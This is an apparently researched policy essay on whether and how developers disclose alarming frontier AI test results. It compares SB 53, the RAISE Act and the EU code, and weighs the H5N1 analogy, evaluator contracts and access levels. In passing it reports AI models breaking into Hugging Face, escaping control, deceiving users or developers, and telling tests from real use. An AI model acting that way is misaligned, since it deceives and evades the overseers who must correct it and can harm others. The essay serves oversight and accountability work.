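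The European Union's AI Act already set binding rules for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice from July 2025, describes one way to comply with them. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act applies to them either way.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
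| What large developers must publish | Their safety framework; a summary of each new model's risk assessments and results | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| What only officials receive | Summaries of the risks from using models inside the company; reports of serious incidents | The same | The full model report; reports of serious incidents |
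| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | In the public summary, protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information; in the official copy, only national security law |
| Whether developers must explain redactions | Yes, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow | The same | Not to the public |
| How long they must keep the full information | Five years | Five years | At least ten years |
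| Who can penalise an improper redaction | The state Attorney General | The state Attorney General | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What California requires

SB 53 covers a model if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a report on each new covered model by the day they release it, which rules out a delay like Google's. They would have had to report on a model like GPT-4.1 only if its training exceeded the computing threshold.

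The report can be part of a system card. It must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum level of detail, so a few sentences might be enough. A developer could comply without describing its methods or giving a human baseline, but its report would then fail most of STREAM's criteria.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of what developers test for. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but only if the model contributes in one of three ways. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover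 helping a human hacker who stays in charge, or speeding up AI research. The European code expressly covers large-scale cyberattacks that a model helps people carry out and the loss of control that could follow from self-improving AI.

California legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version required annual outside audits from 2030, which would have given the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't require audits. A California Legislature analysis of later changes shows that lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and decided that the public would no longer see assessments of models that developers use internally.

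Developers instead send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, as are reports of serious incidents. The legislature reasoned that these documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That concern could justify withholding parts of a document, but lawmakers exempted the documents entirely.

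A developer may redact from its published documents only what is "necessary" to protect one of the interests in the table. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, unless doing so would reveal too much. The law doesn't expressly require the developer to mark where text is missing, though Anthropic did so in its 2025 pilot report. More importantly, the developer keeps the unredacted information and doesn't have to send a copy to anyone.

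### New York's second version

New York's governor signed an earlier version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The earlier version would have given officials more to check. According to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it would have required developers to make their unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, hire an independent auditor every year, and publish a summary of the audit with appropriate redactions.

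New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53, and the wording of its redaction clause is nearly identical. The act drops the audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, and it also drops the officials' access to unredacted protocols. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

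New York's main advantage is a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication. Those rules could require developers to file unredacted test results in confidence, or to explain how they decide what to redact. A separate New York bill would add outside verification that developers follow their own frameworks.

### What Europe requires

The European code gives officials much more information than either American law, but may give the public less. Developers who sign it must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees advanced models, by the time they release the model. They can have up to 15 more working days if the office believes they are acting in good faith and they immediately send an interim report justifying the release.

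The full report must include all test results relevant to the model's risks, how the testers graded them and how much effort they made to draw out the model's capabilities. The final code also kept an earlier draft's requirement to compare risk with and without safeguards. Developers must supply at least five examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the office asks. The examples must be chosen at random, so the company can't pick the most flattering ones.

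Developers may redact this copy only where national security laws that apply to them require it, not for commercial reasons or because the contents are dangerous. In return, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A named recipient, a secure channel and legal duties of confidentiality are in place before anyone has a dangerous result. The US government failed to improvise this kind of restricted access for the H5N1 papers.

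The arrangement works only if officials can judge what they receive. When the Commission published the code, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter wrote that the AI Office had excellent staff but needed many more. They wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit. A small team could easily miss an important result in a long report, and outsiders could not notice the mistake.

The public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce risk. The summary should describe the results at a high level, but developers may remove sensitive material without showing where or explaining why. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that meets the code's test for being at least as safe as an earlier model. The code also lets outside evaluators control the publication of their own findings, subject to any confidentiality agreements. Such agreements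 can greatly limit that control, as Anthropic's power to redact METR's November assessment shows.

### In force in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says that Illinois has also passed a law of this kind. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. As adopted, the Act allowed the Commission to fine them from August 2026.

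President Trump issued an executive order aimed at curbing state AI laws shortly before New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and California was still implementing SB 53 eleven months later, when GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) gave advice on how to do so.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. An agency could therefore block some publication by putting a secrecy clause in a contract, without Congress passing a law. That may be sensible for military work, but it gives federal officials another way to keep a test result private.

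As of December 5, 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appears to have announced a penalty under these rules. That could mean developers are complying, or that the authorities have found violations hard to detect. California's first annual summary of serious incidents is due on January 1, 2027, and will contain only anonymous, combined information.

SB 53 did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the omission was a mistake. OpenAI disclosed the failure even though the law did not require it to.

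### Promises that developers write themselves

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the developer still writes the framework and can word it so vaguely that it is hard to break.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, mostly based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The low scores partly reflect how new the field is, but a company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised more.

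The reviewers often found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important decisions, including whether to pause development. Outsiders can't tell from such wording whether a company has kept its promise, and the reviewers thought it legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without recording the changes or explaining them. SB 53 partly fixes this by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days.

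None of the three instruments requires a developer to decide in advance what it will redact. SB 53 and the RAISE Act list the same ten subjects that a framework must cover, from capability thresholds to cybersecurity, and redaction is not among them. The EU code's list doesn't include it either. A company can therefore see a result before deciding whether it is too sensitive to publish. Anthropic has given general reasons for its redactions, but "commercially sensitive" could describe almost any embarrassing result. A rule written before the test would be more convincing. For example, a developer could promise always to publish whether a model crossed a threshold and never to publish a working procedure.

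### Could a developer hide an alarming result?

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. The developer thinks its safeguards are strong enough and releases the model.

In California, a developer could lawfully redact the model's answers and any method of getting around the safeguards, because publishing them would endanger the public. It would have more trouble arguing that it needed to redact its main conclusion, that the model had crossed a threshold, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both published conclusions like this. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that called the model harmless and redacted the evidence against this would probably break that rule, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

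But the company might not need to redact anything. The law requires only a summary, so the company could write that it had "identified some biological capabilities and applied appropriate safeguards", and it would have no redaction to justify. A court would have to decide whether that sentence was vague enough to be misleading, and the case would not be easy. For example, Anthropic's August statement about how much AI had sped up its research left out the company's doubts but did not contradict its estimate.

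Few people outside the company would know about the result. For a released model, California's officials automatically receive only what the public can read, although GovAI describes SB 53 as relying on companies to disclose evidence about risk while giving public bodies the power to verify it. The Attorney General could go to court, but would first need a reason to suspect that something was missing. Members of the public have no procedure for challenging a redaction, and New York's act states that it gives them no right to sue.

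If the company used the model only internally, it would have to send the state a summary of the risks but would not have to publish a report on the model, so officials would learn more and the public less. The company could not redact the summary, because the right to redact covers only published documents, a limit that Martinez points out in a law review article and treats as a danger to trade secrets. But the company would write the summary itself and could leave out whatever it considered a detail.

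In Europe, a developer that followed the code would have to give the AI Office the test results, examples of the model's answers and its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. The public might see only a general description, with no sign that anything was missing. If the US government classified a finding about an American company's model, American secrecy law might require the company to remove that finding even from the report it sent to the AI Office.

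The methods of enforcement are also hard to combine. The AI Office may hold the complete result for a model that is also sold in California, but the code does not give California's Attorney General the right to see it.

### Protection for employees who speak up

A developer's own staff are the people most likely to notice an improper redaction. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

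If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This demanding standard gives safety staff real help in court.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed who qualified. This limit matters less for test results than for other dangers, because the people who run the tests are among the most likely to be covered. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations.

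Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protection, so it probably does not cover outside evaluators such as METR's staff at Anthropic, who may know exactly what a company has redacted. These evaluators depend on the terms they negotiate with the company.

New York's amended act has no whistleblower protection of its own. The EU code's examples of a healthy company culture include not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities. Any duties under the EU's separate whistleblower law also apply. The experts who led the drafting of the code thought existing protection was inadequate and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel that allows anonymous communication and has clear rules on trade secrets.

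Under California's SB 53, an employee can report an alarming test result to the Attorney General, who may pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. The report is exempt from the state's public records law, and SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who takes the result to a newspaper.

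## Whether the reasons in the H5N1 dispute apply to AI test results

California lets a developer redact only what is "necessary" to protect public safety and a few other interests, but its legislators didn't say how to decide what is necessary. People who argue about this mostly repeat the arguments of the H5N1 dispute. Opponents of publishing the ferret papers said the papers would help attackers. Supporters said they would also help defenders, that other scientists would make the same discovery anyway, that science needs replication, and that the public had a right to know. Some of these arguments are much stronger for AI test results than for the virus, and others are weaker.

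### A score is not a recipe

Fouchier's manuscript contained an alarming result and the methods for repeating it, and the NSABB at first tried to have the result published without the methods. A system card usually contains only the result. Reading that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test doesn't teach anyone virology. The dangerous knowledge is in the model, so a developer usually creates far more risk by releasing a model than by publishing its scores.

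*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper led by Toby Shevlane, distinguishes the risks of sharing test results, test questions and elicitation techniques. A result could show that a new kind of weapon or cyberattack is possible and prompt someone to invest in it. Other people could use a test's questions to train their own models to do the dangerous task better. Elicitation techniques, the prompts and extra training that draw out a model's abilities, may work on similar models. The paper advises particular care with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiments to find. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be sensitive in a way that testing for them is not.

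Testers may also train a dangerous model to study it, a practice Shevlane's paper compares to gain-of-function research. Such a model is the closest counterpart to Fouchier's virus, but a developer can restrict access to the model and still publish its scores.

A bare score can still be an idea hazard. The paper cites a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both already announced that their models reached a biological threshold, so another such announcement would give an attacker little new reason to try.

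### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) explains what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more from published research. Attackers gain from a publication only if they would not have learned the same thing elsewhere and can use it. Defenders must meet the same conditions and also need a solution. Publication helps them most when it brings more people to work on the problem and when there is an effective solution that defenders can spread easily.

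Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume that the habits of software security will suit AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because programmers can patch it, but nobody can patch people against a new pathogen, and there may be no good defence against a nuclear weapon. The table applies their factors to Fouchier's paper and to two kinds of AI finding.

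| | Fouchier's paper | Score of a model that runs only on the developer's servers | Method of strengthening a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn it anyway? | Skilled virologists could probably work it out | Roughly, once they can use the model | Some methods are obvious; others take expert skill to find |
| Could they use it? | Only with a suitable laboratory | Only to choose a model | Yes, on similar models |
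| Is there a defence? | Vaccines and drugs, of uncertain value | Better safeguards or limits on access | Better safeguards, if the developer controls the model |
| How fast could it spread? | Slowly | Quickly, because the developer runs every copy | Quickly on the developer's servers, but not to downloaded copies |

The effect of publishing a score depends largely on whether attackers can get the model. If nobody outside the company can use it, the score helps only someone who might steal it, by showing what is worth stealing. If people can download it, the developer can't repair their copies, and users can train the safeguards away. A high score for a downloadable model is therefore unusually useful to an attacker, but governments also have more need than usual to know about it, because they have to prepare for misuse that the developer can no longer prevent.

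It also matters whether the developer can fix the problem. A weakness in the safeguards of a model on the developer's own servers is much like a software flaw, so a short delay in publishing protects users by giving the developer time to fix it. OpenAI had replaced the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with weak safeguards before SecureBio described the problem publicly. A dangerous ability is harder to deal with because, even if the developer restricts who uses the model, other companies' models will probably gain the same ability.

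How soon attackers will gain a dangerous ability affects the value of keeping test results secret. Suppose a free, downloadable model will match today's best closed model in a year. Withholding the closed model's score would at most keep attackers from noticing the ability for that year, but publishing it would give hospitals, DNA suppliers and governments a year's warning. H5N1 researchers could offer no such forecast, because nobody knew whether or when the wild virus would change. The argument depends on how long downloadable models take to match closed ones in dangerous abilities in particular, and Shevlane's papers contain no estimate of this. If the gap is only a few weeks, defenders gain little from the warning, and if it is many years, secrecy protects more than it does in this example.

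The best reply to Shevlane and Dafoe is that their framework deliberately leaves out benefits unrelated to security, including accountability. That was reasonable for research papers, but accountability is one of the main reasons to publish a model report. A developer that used only their framework would therefore withhold too much.

### Whether others would find or repeat the result

The WHO's experts argued in 2012 that a knowledgeable scientist could fill in whatever the journals cut. That argument is stronger for a publicly available AI model, because anyone with an account can start looking for the ability a test found without building anything. It is weak for an unreleased model, which outsiders can't examine.

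Even if a discovery was bound to happen, an attacker who isn't among the first few to make it may learn something from a publication. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, is an example. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that people discovered it independently several times within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3. Yet *Model evaluation for extreme risks* cites it as an ability that the research community overlooked for many months. Both accounts can be right. A few people found it early, but most researchers didn't know about it until someone published a convincing demonstration.

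Testers can sometimes show that they have revealed little. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported in November 2026 that four popular AI platforms had produced workable attack plans, but it identified the platforms only by letter in its table of results and noted that the underlying information wasn't new.

Replication is a weaker reason to publish full methods in AI than in virology. A virologist with the right laboratory could repeat Fouchier's experiment from a full description. An outsider repeating a developer's test also needs the model, often a version without safeguards, which the developer has good reason to keep private. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that even invited evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Publishing the full method may therefore lead to few replications, while attackers can try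 it on any model they can get.

Publishing a test can also spoil it for later models, a problem virologists don't have. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators need to protect their tests just as developers need to protect their models. It explores cryptographic and hardware methods that might let them work together without revealing the tests or the models.

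Replication is still just as necessary. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards and found that 68% were internal and that developers had funded some of the outside evaluators. Letting a second, independent team test the same model would provide a better check than publishing every prompt, with much less risk.

### A right to know, and a reason to hide

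The H5N1 researchers, Fouchier and Kawaoka, wanted to publish and stood to gain from papers in prestigious journals, while the government that asked them to hold back had no commercial interest in secrecy. AI developers are in nearly the opposite position from the researchers, because they hold the test results and may profit from keeping them secret.

In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Both companies had recently said in public that evaluators should have editorial independence. Unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators working inside one company would take trade secrets to another. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked. Another source told Reuters that the information companies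 most want to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk. Two days after the article was published, Anthropic announced that it would not veto METR's risk analysis.

This conflict of interest makes the right-to-know argument stronger than it was in 2012. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that developers hold the data, logs and models that evaluators need, so they largely control what the evaluators assess, who pays and what becomes public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies.

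A company with bad results can also gain by saying nothing. Buck Shlegeris argues in *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that if people who rate companies make their best guess about an undisclosed practice, a company doing worse than they guess benefits from its silence. But if they assume the worst, the company can dismiss the rating as uninformed. When the ratings project AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor mark for security because it had disclosed little, some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible.

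However, a right to know doesn't cover everything in a test. To hold a developer to account, the public needs to know what the developer found, how confident it is and what it did next, but doesn't need a working procedure for making a pathogen.

### Christiano's case for sharing capability information

In 2023 Christiano, who had helped start the evaluation team that later became METR, argued that sharing test tasks, results and descriptions of AI models' strengths and weaknesses significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI. He was also willing to share some details of how testers had built their AI agents, where these were hard to separate from the results.

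Christiano's main reason was that people who underestimate AI prepare badly for it. A developer may spend too little on preventing theft of its model because it doesn't realise what a thief could do with it. It may also wrongly assume the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond to what they know AI can do, and clear evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

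He worried that publishing would speed up AI progress, since impressive results attract investment and may give researchers ideas. He guessed very roughly that the benefits were five to ten times greater than this harm. The companies pushing hardest were already running short of other things, such as computing power and trained staff, so more enthusiasm wouldn't speed them up much. Their researchers also knew what their models could do, so published results mainly informed everyone else.

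His estimate doesn't apply in 2026, for reasons he gave himself. He expected extra time to become more valuable once AI was dangerous, because more people would be working on the risks and could study them directly. A small acceleration therefore does more harm now than it did in 2023. He also expected dangerous abilities to become more obvious, which would make reporting them less useful. He was writing mainly about AI taking control from people, so he didn't weigh the NSABB's worry that someone might use a published finding to build a weapon.

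Publishing scores might also encourage companies to compete for the highest one. Someone responding to Christiano suggested publishing only the best score that any model achieved on each task. In 2024 Britain's AI institute took a related approach, publishing findings on four leading models without naming them, as Bowen and colleagues note. Governments can learn roughly what AI can do from such reports, which makes them useful as warnings, and attackers don't learn which model to try. But the public can't tell which company needs to improve its safeguards, which makes it hard to hold companies accountable.

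### Cotra's case for publishing evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in September 2026 that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to rely on their judgement about difficult scientific questions. She was writing about the risk that people lose control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure that risk, and Cotra thinks most of companies' existing safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She therefore considers producing better evidence more urgent than checking those claims.

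Cotra expects companies to learn from one another's published evidence. They can't agree on serious safety standards until they know what their rivals do in enough detail to try it themselves. Private sharing between competitors is legally and socially difficult, so researchers read each other's system cards and risk reports, which often leave out the practical details they need. The strongest reply is that a careless rival can use those details too. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that a company which learns it has fallen behind may sacrifice safety to catch up. It suggests that developers promptly tell each other about important alignment failures, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends, but describe the model's training only in outline. That would preserve part of the benefit Cotra wants, but it wouldn't give other companies enough detail to copy a method.

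Publishing evidence would also let scientists outside the companies examine it. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from rapid progress, so Cotra expects them to favour a different balance between safety and speed. Selected scientists could instead read the evidence in confidence, which is reasonable when it contains something hazardous and a system for sharing it already exists. But if the company chooses the scientists, it may leave out its harshest critics.

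Finally, published evidence lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from one that was lenient toward the company. But companies might show evaluators less if they knew that most of it would become public. Shlegeris makes the related point that reports that let readers compare companies give developers more reason to withhold private information. METR's November assessment supports this worry to some extent, since it combined deep access with heavy redaction. A well-informed verdict with little public evidence may sometimes be more accurate than a fully documented one based on poor access, but the public can't tell when it is.

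Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property and won't have time to document everything. METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code, yet Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. That is a practical standard for evaluators, and the November assessment fell well short of it.

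The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* objects to relying on evaluators at all. It argues that they let companies continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous, when the companies should have to prove that their work is safe. This is a serious objection to how governments use tests, but it isn't a reason to keep the results secret, because a company that had to prove its model safe would need to produce even more evidence.

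### Whether published results change what companies do

The case for publishing is much weaker if nobody acts on the results. The best evidence on this comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center. The researchers collected 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 outside reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and judged 179 of the findings to be significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they could find no specific and proportionate public response that the company attributed to the finding. They documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings they could track, and only one case involved binding action.

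The study probably overstates how often companies ignore bad news, because it counts only responses that a company documented and credited to the evaluator. A company may repair a flaw without saying who found it. METR's private questions in 2025 led Anthropic to correct its sabotage report, and the public knows this only because METR described it. So the 86% figure better measures how often outsiders can't confirm a proper response. That is still a serious problem because customers and regulators need to know whether a company has fixed a published flaw.

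The study also can't separate the effect of publication from the effect of the tests themselves. Evaluators often tell the company before they tell the public, so some of the documented repairs might have happened even if the findings had stayed private. Separating the two effects would require comparing published findings with similar ones that evaluators shared only with the company.

Other evidence is mixed. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after several misalignment incidents in 2026. But they already knew about their own incidents, so they might have slowed down without any publicity. Anthropic decided to search its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which is better evidence that one company's publication can change another's behaviour. However, Here & Now's *Left to self-police,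 AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that found leading companies had quietly retreated from some of their safety protocols.

There is even less evidence that published results have helped anyone cause harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* supports its warnings with analogies and, like the Frontier Model Forum's brief, cites no actual case. Investigators would struggle to trace an attack to a table of scores, but developers could check whether dangerous requests to a model increase after a report or ranking draws attention to it. They could safely publish the total number of such requests.

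## Who should decide what is published

Somebody has to weigh these uncertain benefits and harms whenever a test gives an alarming result. In most AI cases so far, the developer has decided what to publish, sometimes with an outside evaluator commenting afterwards. The table compares the developer with five other possible decision-makers.

| Who decides | What they know | Interest in the outcome | Power to enforce | Who can review the decision |
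|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | More than anyone else | Wants to protect its sales, reputation and trade secrets | Holds the evidence and can refuse to share it | Regulators where a law applies, otherwise often nobody |
| Outside evaluator | What the developer lets it see | Wants future access, but also a name for honesty | Can publish what its contract allows | Readers and other evaluators, if it publishes its evidence |
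| Regulator or security agency | What developers report; an agency may also have secret intelligence about attackers | May fear blame for a leak, or want to keep a useful flaw secret | Fines, classification, export controls | Courts and legislatures, though secrecy makes this harder |
| Legislature | Little without expert help | Answers to voters and may gain from publicity | Can pass laws and hold hearings | Voters and courts |
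| Court | What the two sides present | Usually none | Binding orders, once somebody sues | Higher courts |
| Independent board | Depends on its members and their access | Small, if members work outside the industry | Often only advice, as with the NSABB | Whoever appointed it |

Courts are the most neutral of the six, but they are slow. The Dutch dispute over Fouchier's export licence lasted until 2015, three years after *Science* published the paper. A court can settle the rules for future cases, but a developer about to release a model needs an answer within days.

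### When any one party can publish

Several parties often hold the same dangerous finding. Suppose ten laboratories have a finding that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%.

If ten laboratories have the same test result and each decides alone whether to publish it, the one that publishes is the one that most overestimates the benefits. It need not be reckless or selfish, and once it has published, the caution of the other nine makes no difference. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. They recommend that each party try to do what the group as a whole would choose, for example by discussing the decision first or taking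 a vote. A laboratory that can't consult the others can at least ask why none of them has published already.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If publication would do more good than harm, but any of the ten can block it and each has a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that somebody blocks it is again about 40%. Few findings about AI models face ten vetoes, but a finding could easily face four, from the evaluator's own managers, the developer's lawyers, its security staff and a government agency. With four vetoes, there is a 19% chance that somebody blocks a finding that should be published.

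Requiring one other party to agree reduces the ten laboratories' risk from 40% to about 9%. If six of the ten have to agree, it falls to about three in a million. Those figures are far too optimistic for real groups, because people with the same evidence and interests tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where all ten always err together, the risk is 5% under every rule. A vote among AI developers would therefore do little to correct a preference for secrecy that they all share.

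Wrongly publishing a finding is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding one. Nobody can withdraw a published method for making a pathogen, but a developer can publish a withheld finding later. This is a good reason to let any single party veto the publication of a working method of attack, but not the news that a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a late warning may be useless.

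### What the contracts allow

Contracts currently settle most of these questions for outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out possible terms for embedded evaluators like METR's team at Anthropic. It recommends that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could ask for redactions, but the evaluator would keep control of the text.

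Charnock and colleagues also describe an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of all findings. The public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. Such a clause could be useful because a nervous developer might otherwise not let evaluators in at all, and even a private assessment can lead the company to fix a fault. Developers would also have a reason not to use the clause, since readers who saw an assessment with no findings would suspect serious problems. But some readers might be reassured simply because an assessment took place. Charnock and colleagues present the clause as an option but do not recommend it. They want developers to guarantee that they can't block findings.

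Actual contracts have given developers more control than that. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced new assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, also published its terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

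| | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | Transluce's terms | Apollo Research's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer may redact | Narrowly defined sensitive information, never a finding just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
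| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Must say whether they are material to its conclusions | May say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions | May explain how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Other limits on publication | None | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

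The limit on internal models is the most serious of these. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and if that model turns out to deceive its users, Transluce can't publish the result. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep details of an unreleased model private, but the contract also bars Transluce from reporting a general conclusion that doesn't describe the model. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least somebody outside the company's management will read them.

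Apollo's rule about conversations protects OpenAI from having rumours published as facts. It also gives the company some control over the most candid evidence. If an engineer mentions that a safeguard often fails, Apollo has to find independent proof or ask OpenAI to confirm it. Apollo can tell the public when OpenAI refuses and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions, which should discourage the company from refusing.

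OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that the company had not kept this promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise, but was glad it had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to.

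Mowshowitz was more doubtful about Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main audience for its work, so he thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and been turned down. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but the public has less reason to treat the company as an independent judge of what OpenAI should disclose.

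### Access and deadlines

What an evaluator can publish depends on how much the developer reveals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. At AL1, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, but learn little else about it. At AL2, they also get substantial information about the model and a limited view of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At AL3, they get comprehensive information and full access to the model's internals, including the ability to train it further.

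The paper suggests AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. The time allowed for testing also matters. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the paper's longest category for testing time is more than 20 working days.

Stating which of these access levels evaluators had would help readers interpret a verdict without revealing anything useful to an attacker. A finding of no dangerous capability is much weaker evidence after five days at AL1 than after a month at AL3. But evaluators with deeper access also learn more that could do harm if it leaked, such as how a model's safety filters fail. Developers will therefore probably want the most control over publishing the evaluations that produce the best evidence.

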